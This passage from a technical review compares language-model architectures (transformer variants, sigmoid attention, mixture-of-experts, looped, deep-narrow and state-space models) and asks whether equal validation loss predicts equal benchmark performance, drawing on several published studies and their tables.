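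The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search and mixes convolutions with attention. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled its largest version poorly. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder. MLP-Mixer replaces the encoder's attention with learned weights for combining positions that do not depend on the text.

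The gaps are easier to judge when converted into loss. By interpolation between the published sizes, an ordinary transformer would match Funnel Transformer XL's SuperGLUE score of 68.0 at a loss of about 1.94, 0.33 nats above Funnel's own. It would match MLP-Mixer XL's 58.9 at a loss of about 2.36, 0.75 nats above Mixer's. An ordinary transformer with that loss would have fewer than 60 million parameters, while MLP-Mixer XL has 2.9 billion.

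The next table compares the SuperGLUE score of a large model of each kind with an ordinary transformer's score at the same loss, again estimated by interpolation. The last column gives the slope of a line that Tay and colleagues fitted to each architecture's task scores and pre-training performance across all its sizes. They don't give units, but a higher slope means that scores rise faster as loss falls. The ordinary transformer's slope was 0.49.

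| Model | Main change | Loss | SuperGLUE | Ordinary transformer at that loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU-Transformer XL | Gated feed-forward layers | 1.49 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 0.46 |
| MoS-Transformer Large | Blends several output distributions | 1.56 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 0.47 |
| Evolved Transformer XL | Convolutions alongside attention | 1.55 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 0.47 |
| Universal Transformer Large | Reuses the same layers | 1.67 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 0.35 |
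| Switch Transformer Large | Mixture of experts | 1.56 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 0.58 |
| LConv XL | Convolutions instead of attention | 1.75 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 0.48 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | Shortens the input | 1.61 | 68.0 | 78.3 | 0.46 |
| Performer Large | Cheaper approximation of attention | 2.16 | 52.4 | 62.7 | 0.24 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | Fixed mixing instead of attention | 1.61 | 58.9 | 78.3 | −0.02 |

The first three models, which stay close to the transformer, score within two points of the score expected from their loss. The Universal and Switch Transformers score three or four points below the expected score. The last four models change how information from different tokens is combined, and they all score about ten points or more below it.

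A gap between any single pair of models may be due to chance. GLU-Transformer Large had the same loss as MoS-Transformer Large but scored 74.3 on SuperGLUE, over five points lower and slightly below a GLU model a third of its size. That was probably an unlucky run. The ten-point gaps are more trustworthy because they recur at other sizes. The Funnel Transformer fell short by about 5 points in its small version, 8 or 9 in its base and large versions, and 10 in its largest.

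Most of these differences don't show up in the slopes. LConv and the Funnel Transformer have almost the same slope as the ordinary transformer, because their scores improve at about the same rate from a lower starting point. A researcher who looked only at slopes would conclude that a given loss predicts the same performance for all three. MLP-Mixer and ALBERT do stand out by slope. MLP-Mixer's loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61 across four sizes while its GLUE score dropped from 65.4 to 57.3. As ALBERT, which shares one set of parameters across all layers, grew, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20 but its SQuAD score dropped from 77.1 to 27.3, giving a slope of −1.67. Tay and colleagues suspect their version was hard to scale because it also shared parameters between the encoder and decoder.

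They also suggest why the convolutional models did badly. A SuperGLUE item often contains two pieces of text, such as a passage and a question, and the encoder has to relate them. Attention can link any two tokens according to what they mean. A convolution combines nearby tokens, which is often enough to fill in a missing phrase but not to match a question with a sentence far away. This explanation is plausible for LConv, but it can't account for the Funnel Transformer's poor results, since that model keeps its attention.

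Tay and colleagues give no task scores from before fine-tuning, so the study also does not show whether the weak models learned less of use in pre-training or adapted badly in fine-tuning. They used one fine-tuning recipe for every architecture, and MLP-Mixer in particular might have needed a different one, because its mixing weights are tied to fixed positions and a fine-tuning example may arrange its text quite differently from a web page.

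The results also count against the advice of Hestness and colleagues to compare architectures at small scale and then scale up the best one. The Evolved Transformer scored higher than the ordinary transformer on SuperGLUE in its two smallest versions (57.1 against 56.9, and 66.2 against 65.3), but lower at the next size (70.5 against 74.0).

### Smaller changes and a measure of noise

Architectures like MLP-Mixer are very different from those developers now use for language models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, researchers at Tencent tested smaller changes. They trained 20 versions of a Llama-style transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, including the unmodified baseline. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024, with the same training settings and almost exactly the same amount of compute. They then measured each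 version's average accuracy on 12 standard tests, without fine-tuning.

Unlike the two Google studies, this one measured how much task scores vary by chance. The researchers trained the baseline with three different random seeds, and its average accuracy was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. When they retrained it on a different make of chip, the average changed by only 0.01 points, although the validation loss differed by 0.015 nats and the BoolQ score by 2.9 points. Averaging over 12 tests therefore removes a lot of noise, and a difference of several points in the average is far too large to be due to chance.

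Only two of the changes improved the average by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

The researchers published final losses for six of the 20 versions. The last column of the table below roughly estimates how much the score should have changed, given the difference in loss. The estimate uses the rate from Gadre's fitted curves, about two points of accuracy per 0.1 nats. Those curves were fitted to other models, texts and tests, so only large discrepancies are meaningful.

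| Version | Loss | Average score | Change from baseline | Change expected from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% | | |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% | −16.1 | −1.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% | −6.1 | −6.6 |

AttnRes changes how layers pass their results to later layers, and its score fell by about as much as expected from its loss. SSMax scored almost the same as AttnRes, although its loss was 0.25 nats lower.

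Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both change the softmax. An ordinary transformer scores every token it can see for relevance, and the softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Sigmoid Attention weights each token separately, so the weights need not add up to one. SSMax keeps the softmax but first multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the length of the text. The two variants' losses were 2.4% and 3.0% above the baseline's, so a developer who looked at loss alone would have judged them slightly worse than an ordinary transformer.

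Sigmoid Attention's 16-point fall left it scoring about as well as guessing, which would average roughly 31%, going by the number of options in each test. The model scored 32.2%, and a second Sigmoid Attention model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 31.9%, against 49.9% for the baseline of that size. Both models still predicted ordinary text nearly as well as the baseline.

The evidence on SSMax is weaker. The researchers report that its accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test, but drops of that size can't produce the reported average of 6.2. If the separate drops are right and the average is wrong, SSMax did roughly as its loss predicts. A larger run can't be used to check this, because SSMax failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The figures for Sigmoid Attention are also inconsistent. Its accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero on one test, LAMBADA, and reportedly by 3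 to 8 points on each of the others, which makes an average drop of at most 11 points, less than the reported average. However, the larger Sigmoid Attention model confirms that something went badly wrong.

### Could short prompts explain the failures?

The Tencent researchers think both changes make it harder for a model to concentrate its attention on a single token. To predict the last word of a LAMBADA passage, a model often has to find one particular earlier word, and they argue that it can't do this reliably if its attention weights don't have to add up to one.

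Earlier results with sigmoid attention are hard to reconcile with this. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues trained models at Apple with 1 billion parameters on 2,048-token sequences. The sigmoid version matched the softmax version's training loss and averaged 49.5% on the tests, against 49.4%. On LAMBADA it got 59.7%, against 58.4%. With longer sequences, the sigmoid version became slightly unstable and fell a point behind until the researchers added an extra normalisation step. At 7 billion parameters, with that step in both versions, sigmoid again did slightly better. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) reports similar results from a model with 1 billion parameters, though it closely followed an existing set-up. Evidently, a model can find a word in a passage even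 if its attention weights don't add up to one. Softpick's weights don't add up to one either, and it had the best average in the Tencent study.

Another possible explanation is that both modified formulas contain the length of the text. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and the Tencent researchers don't test it.

In the Tencent version of Sigmoid Attention, the weight on a token with attention score $z$ is

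$$\frac{\text{sigmoid}(z+b)}{n}$$

where $b$ is a learned constant and $n$ is the sequence length. During training $n$ was always 1,024, and the validation text came in sequences of 1,024 tokens too. Most test questions are much shorter. If the program sets $n$ to the length of the prompt, then on a 64-token question every weight is 16 times larger than it would have been for the same 64 tokens at the start of a training sequence. Nothing in training prepared the later layers for that. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this problem, because its prediction for a token depends only on the tokens before it, however long the sequence is.

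SSMax multiplies the attention scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is learned. Going from 1,024 tokens to 64 cuts $\ln n$ from 6.9 to 4.2, so the scores shrink by 40% and attention spreads out. Suppose that in training one token's score is 5 higher than the scores of 63 others, which are all equal. It then gets

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+63} \approx 70\%$$

of the attention. With the smaller factor its lead is only 3, and its share drops to 24%. This is a milder disturbance than weights 16 times too large, which would fit the milder failure.

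Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, introduced SSMax and defined $n$ differently, as the number of tokens visible at each position. The model therefore trains with every value of $n$ from 1, at the first token of a sequence, to 1,024, at the last. In Nakanishi's experiments, SSMax lowered the training loss slightly, by about 0.008 nats. The Tencent researchers give $\ln n$ as about 6.9 at their training length, which suggests that they used one value for the whole sequence. If they used Nakanishi's definition instead, the length explanation fails for SSMax.

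Softpick also gives reason to doubt the length explanation, because its formula also contains $n$, defined as the number of tokens attended to, and it did well. Ramapuram and colleagues got good results after subtracting $\ln n$ from every attention score in their own models, but they don't specify whether they recalculated it for each short test prompt or kept it at its training value. Their results count against the length explanation if they recalculated it, and support the explanation if they didn't.

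SSMax may also have had a poor starting point. Its initial multiplier was about 8.2, which made attention at least eight times as sharp as usual at the start of training. The Tencent researchers describe this multiplier as a close match for the ordinary transformer, but they compare its reciprocal, 0.12, with 0.125, the number an ordinary transformer multiplies its attention scores by. The sharper start could have contributed to the higher loss and the failure at 3 billion parameters, but it doesn't explain why test scores would fall further than expected from the loss.

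An easy way to check the length explanation would be to rerun the tests with $n$ fixed at 1,024, or to measure the loss on short pieces of text. If the explanation is right, the Sigmoid Attention model may have learned about as much as the baseline, and the failure did not show up in the validation loss only because all the validation text had the same length as the training text.

### Reconciling the results with the loss-to-loss curves

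Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture has little effect on the curve relating validation loss to loss on other text and on test answers. Tay and colleagues found gaps of ten or twenty points between models with equal loss. Both results can be right, because the two groups tested different architectures and measured different things.

The choice of architectures probably matters most. Tay and colleagues also found that equal loss goes with similar scores among models close to the ordinary transformer, and Llama and GPT are about as closely related as the models in that group. Mamba is much further from a transformer, but it competes with transformers as a language model, and what it carries forward from earlier text depends on the content of that text. The worst performers in the Google studies mostly lack any similar content-dependent mechanism in their encoders. Tay's study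 includes no state-space models, and Mayilvahanan's includes none of Tay's unusual encoders, so neither group tested the cases that would challenge its own result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether an architecture could fit the data well but follow a different curve, and MLP-Mixer looks like one that does, as far as task scores go.

Another difference is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models straight after pre-training, whereas both Google studies fine-tuned theirs first, which adds a chance for architectures to diverge. Fine-tuning doesn't always separate them. In a study of reading comprehension by Awadalla and colleagues (2022), which Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite, fine-tuned encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models all followed the same trend. That trend related accuracy on one test to accuracy on another, so an architecture that did badly on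 both would still lie on the line, and the finding doesn't contradict Tay's. The Sigmoid Attention result shows that a large gap can also appear without fine-tuning, whatever its cause turns out to be.

The studies also used different measures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used answer loss, which ignores the wrong options, while the other three studies mostly used accuracy or similar scores. It is unknown how much of the disagreement this explains. MLP-Mixer might look just as bad on answer loss, but Tay and colleagues didn't publish answer losses. Sigmoid Attention would probably look just as bad if short prompts caused its poor results, because answer loss is computed from the same short prompts.

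Differences between architectures are also harder to detect when the models are weak. The direct comparisons between Mamba and Llama used models with about 420 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. In each pair below, the two models had equal loss on text from their own training corpus.

| Training text | Loss on that text, both models | Average answer loss, Mamba | Average answer loss, Llama |
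|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The agreement is very close for two of the corpora. But an answer loss of 4.7 nats means that the models typically gave each token of the correct answer a probability of about 1%. Comparing models that do this poorly gives little evidence about which architecture is better at finding answers. The Funnel Transformer's shortfall doubled between its small and its largest version, so a comparison that stopped at the small one would have understated the problem by half.

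Finally, the tests may miss real differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that after careful tuning, transformers and most linear models (a group that includes Mamba's successor, Mamba2) score about the same on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. It raises the question of whether the architectures are equal or the tests can't distinguish them. An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), gives some evidence that the tests are the problem. It compared models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The linear models did worse than transformers on tasks that required writing out an answer, even when the prompt was shorter than the training sequences. The gap was wider on tasks that required finding information in the prompt. The loss-to-loss curves use only standard multiple-choice tests.

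## Memory and reasoning in mixture-of-experts, looped and deep models

Models with equal loss can be good at different things because there is more than one way to lower the loss. To continue "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model must have stored the answer during training. To continue "315 + 120 + 45 + 824 =", it has to calculate, since it has probably never seen that sum.

A model's capacity to store information depends mainly on its number of parameters, while its ability to calculate depends more on how much computation it does per token and how many sequential steps it can take. Enlarging an ordinary transformer usually increases both storage and computation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, so it can store more with little extra computation per token. A looped model runs the same layers several times, which increases computation without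 adding parameters.

Suppose 5% of the tokens in a corpus depend on a stored fact and another 5% on a calculation. One model has a loss of 1 nat on the facts and 3 on the calculations, and another has the reverse. If they have the same loss on the rest of the text, their validation losses are identical. But the first model typically gives the right fact a probability of 37% and the right result only 5%, while the second typically gives them 5% and 37%.

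### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward blocks with sets of alternative blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router gives every expert a score $h_i$, turns the scores into probabilities, and sends the token to the $k$ most probable experts. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

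$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that represents the token and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. With 64 experts and $k = 2$, the layer stores 64 blocks but computes with only two of them.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. To stop the router from overusing a few experts, they added a penalty to the training loss for each such layer,

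$$0.01 \times N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With 128 experts, the penalty is 0.01 if the router spreads the tokens evenly, and 1.28 if it sends them all to one expert with complete confidence.

A mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in every other layer did as much computation per token as T5-Base, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). After 100,000 training steps, its loss on C4 was 1.56, against 1.73 for T5-Base. The larger T5-Large reached 1.55, but processed fewer than half as many examples per second as the mixture-of-experts model. Adding experts can therefore lower the loss without more computation per token.

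In an appendix, Fedus and colleagues plotted task scores against loss for Switch and dense models. At small and medium sizes, the two kinds did about equally well on SuperGLUE at the same perplexity, but among the largest models, the dense ones often did better. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the Switch models did better at the same perplexity. Fedus and colleagues warned that they had too few results to be sure of either pattern, and that fine-tuning sparse models is complicated.

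Two of the largest Switch Transformer models had similar perplexities but used different amounts of computation. Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters. Switch-XXL had only 395 billion but did about ten times as much computation per token, and it scored 89.6 on SQuAD against 87.7 for Switch-C. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so extra stored knowledge should help little. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with extra parameters helping memory more than reasoning. So is the Switch Transformer's shortfall of nearly four points on SuperGLUE in the 2022 comparison of architectures by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues.

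### What extra experts can't compute

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) gave the account a mathematical form in *Mixture of Parrots*. Their example of reasoning is deciding whether a graph, given as a list of links between points, contains a path of exactly two links from a start to a destination. Such a path exists if some point is linked to both.

Take a transformer with one layer of width $m$ and $H$ attention heads. Attention has to compress the whole list into $mH$ numbers before any expert can work on it, and each number carries roughly $\log N$ bits for an input of $N$ tokens. Checking whether the start and the destination share a neighbour takes about as many bits as there are points in the graph. If the graph has $|V|$ points, the model therefore needs

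$$mH \geq c\,\frac{|V|}{\log N}$$

for some constant $c$. The experts come after this bottleneck, so adding more of them can't restore information that attention has already lost. A dense transformer with width $|V|$ and a single head can solve the problem.

If a dense model and a sparse model with $K$ experts have equal total parameters, the sparse model must be about $\sqrt{K}$ times narrower. With 64 experts, it has an eighth of the dense model's width. With more than roughly $(\log N)^2$ experts, the sparse model is too narrow to solve the problem.

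For memorisation, the comparison comes out the other way. Suppose a model has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of $n$ random inputs. There are $2^n$ possible sets of labels, so a dense model needs about $n$ parameters to be able to represent any of them, and it uses all those parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model can divide the inputs among its experts, so that each expert learns only $n/K$ labels. It then uses about

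$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

parameters per input, where the second term is the router. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, this comes to about 20,000 parameters, against a million for the dense model, if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

The limit in the graph result comes from the model's width, so a dense model as narrow as the sparse one faces it too. The proof covers only a single layer, whereas real language models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps. The result explains why experts might fail to help with some kinds of reasoning, but not how large the effect should be in practice.

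In experiments closer to practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to memorise phone books of up to 3 million invented names and numbers, and recorded the largest book each could recall with 90% accuracy. That size depended on total parameters. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. They also trained models to find the shortest path in graphs with 50 points. Accuracy on this task depended on active parameters, and adding experts did not consistently improve it.

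They then trained 20-layer language models, with up to 2.1 billion parameters, on about 63 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. With the same total number of parameters, sparse and dense models did about equally well on five tests of world knowledge, but the sparse models did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the dense models also had the advantage of more computation.

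When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with equal validation perplexity, the sparse models were no longer worse at reasoning. They did about the same on commonsense and mathematics, and better on world knowledge. At equal loss, these results therefore support the claim that sparse models have better memory, but not the claim that they reason worse. If the sparse models predict factual text better and have the same average loss, they must predict some other text worse, but the reasoning tests did not show which text.

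The training text may have favoured memorisation because it included three passes over Wikipedia, the source of many facts in the knowledge tests, and three copies of those tests' training questions. There was also some evidence of memorisation in mathematics, where the sparse models above 159 million parameters had a larger gap than the dense ones between accuracy on problems from the training text and accuracy on new problems.

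### When lower loss comes with worse mathematics

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts sometimes lowered the loss but made a model worse at mathematics. Their models had 16 layers, 8 to 256 experts per layer, and 2 to 16 active experts per token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics.

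With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts lowered training loss, validation loss, and answer loss on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Answer loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Plus, a harder version of it, fell at first and then rose. GSM8K accuracy also stopped improving consistently and in some cases fell. Ordinary overfitting to the training text can't explain this, because validation loss was still falling.

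Models with more active parameters reached a lower training loss before their performance on mathematics began to worsen. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token did better on mathematics, while scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag hardly depended on how sparse the model was.

Nakamura and colleagues also linked the decline to the amount of training text per parameter. Accuracy on mathematics peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters. With 125 billion tokens, that is a model of about 6 billion parameters. They suggest that in larger models each expert sees too little text to learn to reason well, though the extra capacity still helps with facts.

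This could be why Jelassi and colleagues found no disadvantage in reasoning at equal perplexity. Their largest models had about 30 training tokens per parameter, so none reached the range where Nakamura's models got worse.

Nakamura and colleagues still found the decline after removing GSM8K's training problems, and synthetic problems based on them, from the corpus. They also found it when they took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts, and when they trained the models further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Combining the reduced corpus with reinforcement learning changed the pattern somewhat, which they left for later work. Activating more experts only at test time brought no lasting improvement. A separate set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same decline on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP.

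It is less clear whether more data would remove the decline. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model, with 16 experts and two active, on 1 trillion tokens as well as on 125 billion:

| Training text | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion tokens | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Factual knowledge improved far more than mathematics in the longer run, but that run also used a different data mixture. Based on the published sizes of the sources, mathematics made up only about 7% of the mixture, so the model was trained on roughly twice as much mathematics as in the shorter run and 19 times as much web text. The smaller gain in mathematics therefore may not be evidence against the idea that a shortage of data holds reasoning back. A fair test would keep the mixture fixed and train several models with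 different numbers of experts.

Researchers also disagree about which tests measure memory and which measure reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues grouped HellaSwag with TriviaQA as a test of memorisation, whereas Jelassi and colleagues counted it as a test of reasoning. HellaSwag is close to ordinary text prediction, so its score may follow validation loss for reasons that have little to do with memorisation or reasoning.

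### Sparse and dense models with equal resources

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) examines whether a sparse model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters, training computation and data. A sparse model does less computation per token, so it can train on more tokens with the same total computation. Jelassi and colleagues did not give their sparse models this extra training.

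Among models with 2 billion parameters, the best sparse model had about 20% of its parameters active. It trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as a dense model with equal computation, and its validation loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower. Its loss was only 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with nearly twice the computation. At 7 billion parameters, the best active share was again about 20%. Repeating a smaller dataset instead of using new text raised the loss only slightly, and the sparse model still had a lower loss than a dense model with equal resources.

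The published task scores for the 7-billion-parameter models use a dense model with about 1.9 times the computation of the sparse ones:

| Test | Dense | Sparse, new text | Sparse, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

With new text, the sparse model beat the dense one on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, including most of those for reasoning and mathematics, despite its smaller compute budget. This is good evidence that sparse models don't necessarily reason worse than dense ones. With repeated text, the sparse model did worse on 11 of the 16, and its MMLU score fell to chance level. Its validation loss changed very little, so loss was a poor guide to knowledge here even within one architecture.

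These scores don't show how the two kinds of model compare on tasks when all three resources are equal, because the dense model had much more computation. The advantage also depended on the share of active parameters. Before fine-tuning, sparse models with less than 20% of their parameters active did worse than dense ones in every category. Those with a larger share did better on knowledge but worse on reasoning.

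The studies conflict less when one looks at what each comparison holds equal:

| Held equal | Study | Knowledge tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Fedus and colleagues | Sparse better | Dense often better at the largest sizes |
| Loss | Jelassi and colleagues | Sparse better | About equal |
| Loss | Nakamura and colleagues | About equal at any sparsity | Better with more active parameters |
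| Total parameters and tokens | Jelassi and colleagues | About equal | Dense better |
| Computation and tokens | Nakamura and colleagues | Sparser better | Denser better at high compute |
| Total parameters, with more computation for the dense model | Li and colleagues | Sparse mostly better | Sparse mostly better |

Only the first three rows bear directly on whether loss means the same thing for different architectures. A sparse model can perform better at equal resources simply because it reaches a lower loss. Of these, Nakamura's comparison gives the strongest evidence of a difference in reasoning, but it covers only sparse models.

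### Running the same layers again

Looped models test the account in the opposite way, by adding computation without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple experiment in which models had to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. A one-layer model got none of the sums right, but a model trained with its single layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, almost as many as a 12-layer model with 12 times the parameters.

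They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The baseline had 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters. In the table's closed-book tests, the model has to recall facts from memory, while the open-book tests supply a passage. In the "chains" tests, the model has to give the value of a variable after a short series of assignments, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics | Chains |
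|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 layers, run three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 8 layers | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The 12-layer looped model scored five points higher on mathematics than the baseline, which had twice as many distinct layers and a loss about 0.065 nats lower. Both did the same amount of computation per token. Some of that lead is probably luck, since the other looped models scored between 24.8 and 29.8. One of them, which had the same number of parameters as the 12-layer looped model but repeated only its middle layers, had a better perplexity (7.81) but scored only 28.3.

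Two other pairs in the table nearly match in perplexity, and so in loss. The first is the 8-layer model run three times and the ordinary 12-layer model, and the second is the 4-layer model run six times and the ordinary 8-layer model. In both pairs, the two models scored within half a point of each other on closed-book questions, but the looped model scored about four points higher on open-book questions. The looped model also led by 19.6 points on chains and 1.7 on mathematics in the first pair, and by 23.9 and 7.7 in the second. The looped models had fewer parameters but did two or three times as much computation per token.

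Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted scores against loss during training. Closed-book scores followed nearly the same line for looped and ordinary models, but the looped models did better on the open-book and mathematics tests at the same loss. The memory-reasoning account predicts this result, which here doesn't depend on comparing a single pair of finished models.

More computation is only part of the explanation. Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary 24-layer models with an added term in the training objective that pushed successive blocks of layers towards similar parameters. These models matched the baseline in computation and number of parameters. The best of them had a perplexity of 7.38, against the baseline's 7.40, and scored 36.4 on mathematics, against 29.3. Four other versions gained between 1.7 and 3.5 points on mathematics, though one of them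 did worse on chains. Since the best model's loss was also nearly equal to the baseline's, something about having similar layers seems to help.

That version was also slightly better on closed-book questions, so it gained mathematical ability without losing factual knowledge. The account explains why architectures may favour memory or reasoning, but a model can improve at both with no noticeable change in average loss.

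In earlier work from 2024, Saunshi and colleagues studied gradual stacking, where training starts with a shallow model and repeatedly copies some of its layers to make it deeper. Their version, MidAS, shortened pre-training and improved reasoning at the same perplexity. They suspected that copying makes the layers resemble those of a looped model, and the later experiments support this. They still leave open why similar layers should help reasoning.

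Reusing layers doesn't always help. In the 2022 comparison by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, the Universal Transformer fell short on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, though SuperGLUE may require different abilities from arithmetic and chains of assignments.

### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Making a model deeper and narrower also gives it more steps of computation, with little or no change in its number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the shape this way barely affects the loss. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this for pre-training but found that shape mattered considerably after fine-tuning. They trained over 200 versions of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer, on C4 and fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks.

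| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, 24 layers | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 88.7 |
| Large, 36 layers | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 87.2 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| XXL, 24 layers | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| XL, 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 86.9 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

The 36-layer Large model did better than the ordinary XL model on all three sets of tasks, despite having a higher loss, well under half the parameters and needing less computation. The 32-layer XL model did about as well as XXL with a third of the parameters, although its loss was 0.07 nats higher. In both pairs, the wider model had the lower loss.

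The scores differ by only about a point, and the study by Narang and colleagues suggests that fine-tuned scores can vary by more than that by chance. So the evidence that the wider models' lower loss brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence that the deeper models were superior. Tay and colleagues also accept that lower loss goes with better scores across a wide range of sizes. They are concerned with models of similar size, which developers usually have to choose between.

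In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) made a more recent comparison, using decoder-only language models without fine-tuning. They trained two 3-billion-parameter transformers on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 layers of width 1,024 and the other with 128 layers of width 2,048. They count attention and feed-forward blocks as separate layers, so the usual count would be 256 and 64.

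The wide model had the lower training loss, but the two models' average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost the same, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model did better on GSM8K (38.1% to 35.3%) and MMLU (52.9% to 51.5%), which Chen and Wei take as a sign that depth helps with complex reasoning. But the wide model did better on eight of the 14 benchmarks, and MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge, so the results don't show a clear split between memory and reasoning.

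The deep model also trained with twice the peak learning rate of the wide one. In a separate experiment, Chen and Wei trained the same deep design at the wide model's learning rate, and it averaged 49.4 and scored 31.1% on GSM8K, both worse than the wide model. Halving the learning rate therefore changed the deep model's average far more than the choice between depth and width did.

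## Recall and long context in state-space and efficient-attention models

A model needs information from its input as well as the facts stored in its parameters. To answer a question about a contract, it may have to find one clause tens of thousands of tokens back and repeat a figure from it exactly. Architectures differ widely in this ability, but models with very different recall can have almost the same validation loss because so few tokens depend on it.

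### How earlier text stays available

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Full attention compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, then averages their values, giving the most weight to the best matches:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

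where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The layer has to keep every key and value, so its memory grows with the text, and the work of reading a whole text grows with the square of its length. Sliding-window attention limits the sum to the last $w$ tokens. Anything older can reach the current token only indirectly, moving at most one window per layer.

State-space and linear-attention layers instead keep a table of numbers, $S$, whose size never changes. In simplified form, Mamba-2 updates and reads its table like this:

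$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The layer calculates $\gamma_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token, and it determines how much of the old table survives.

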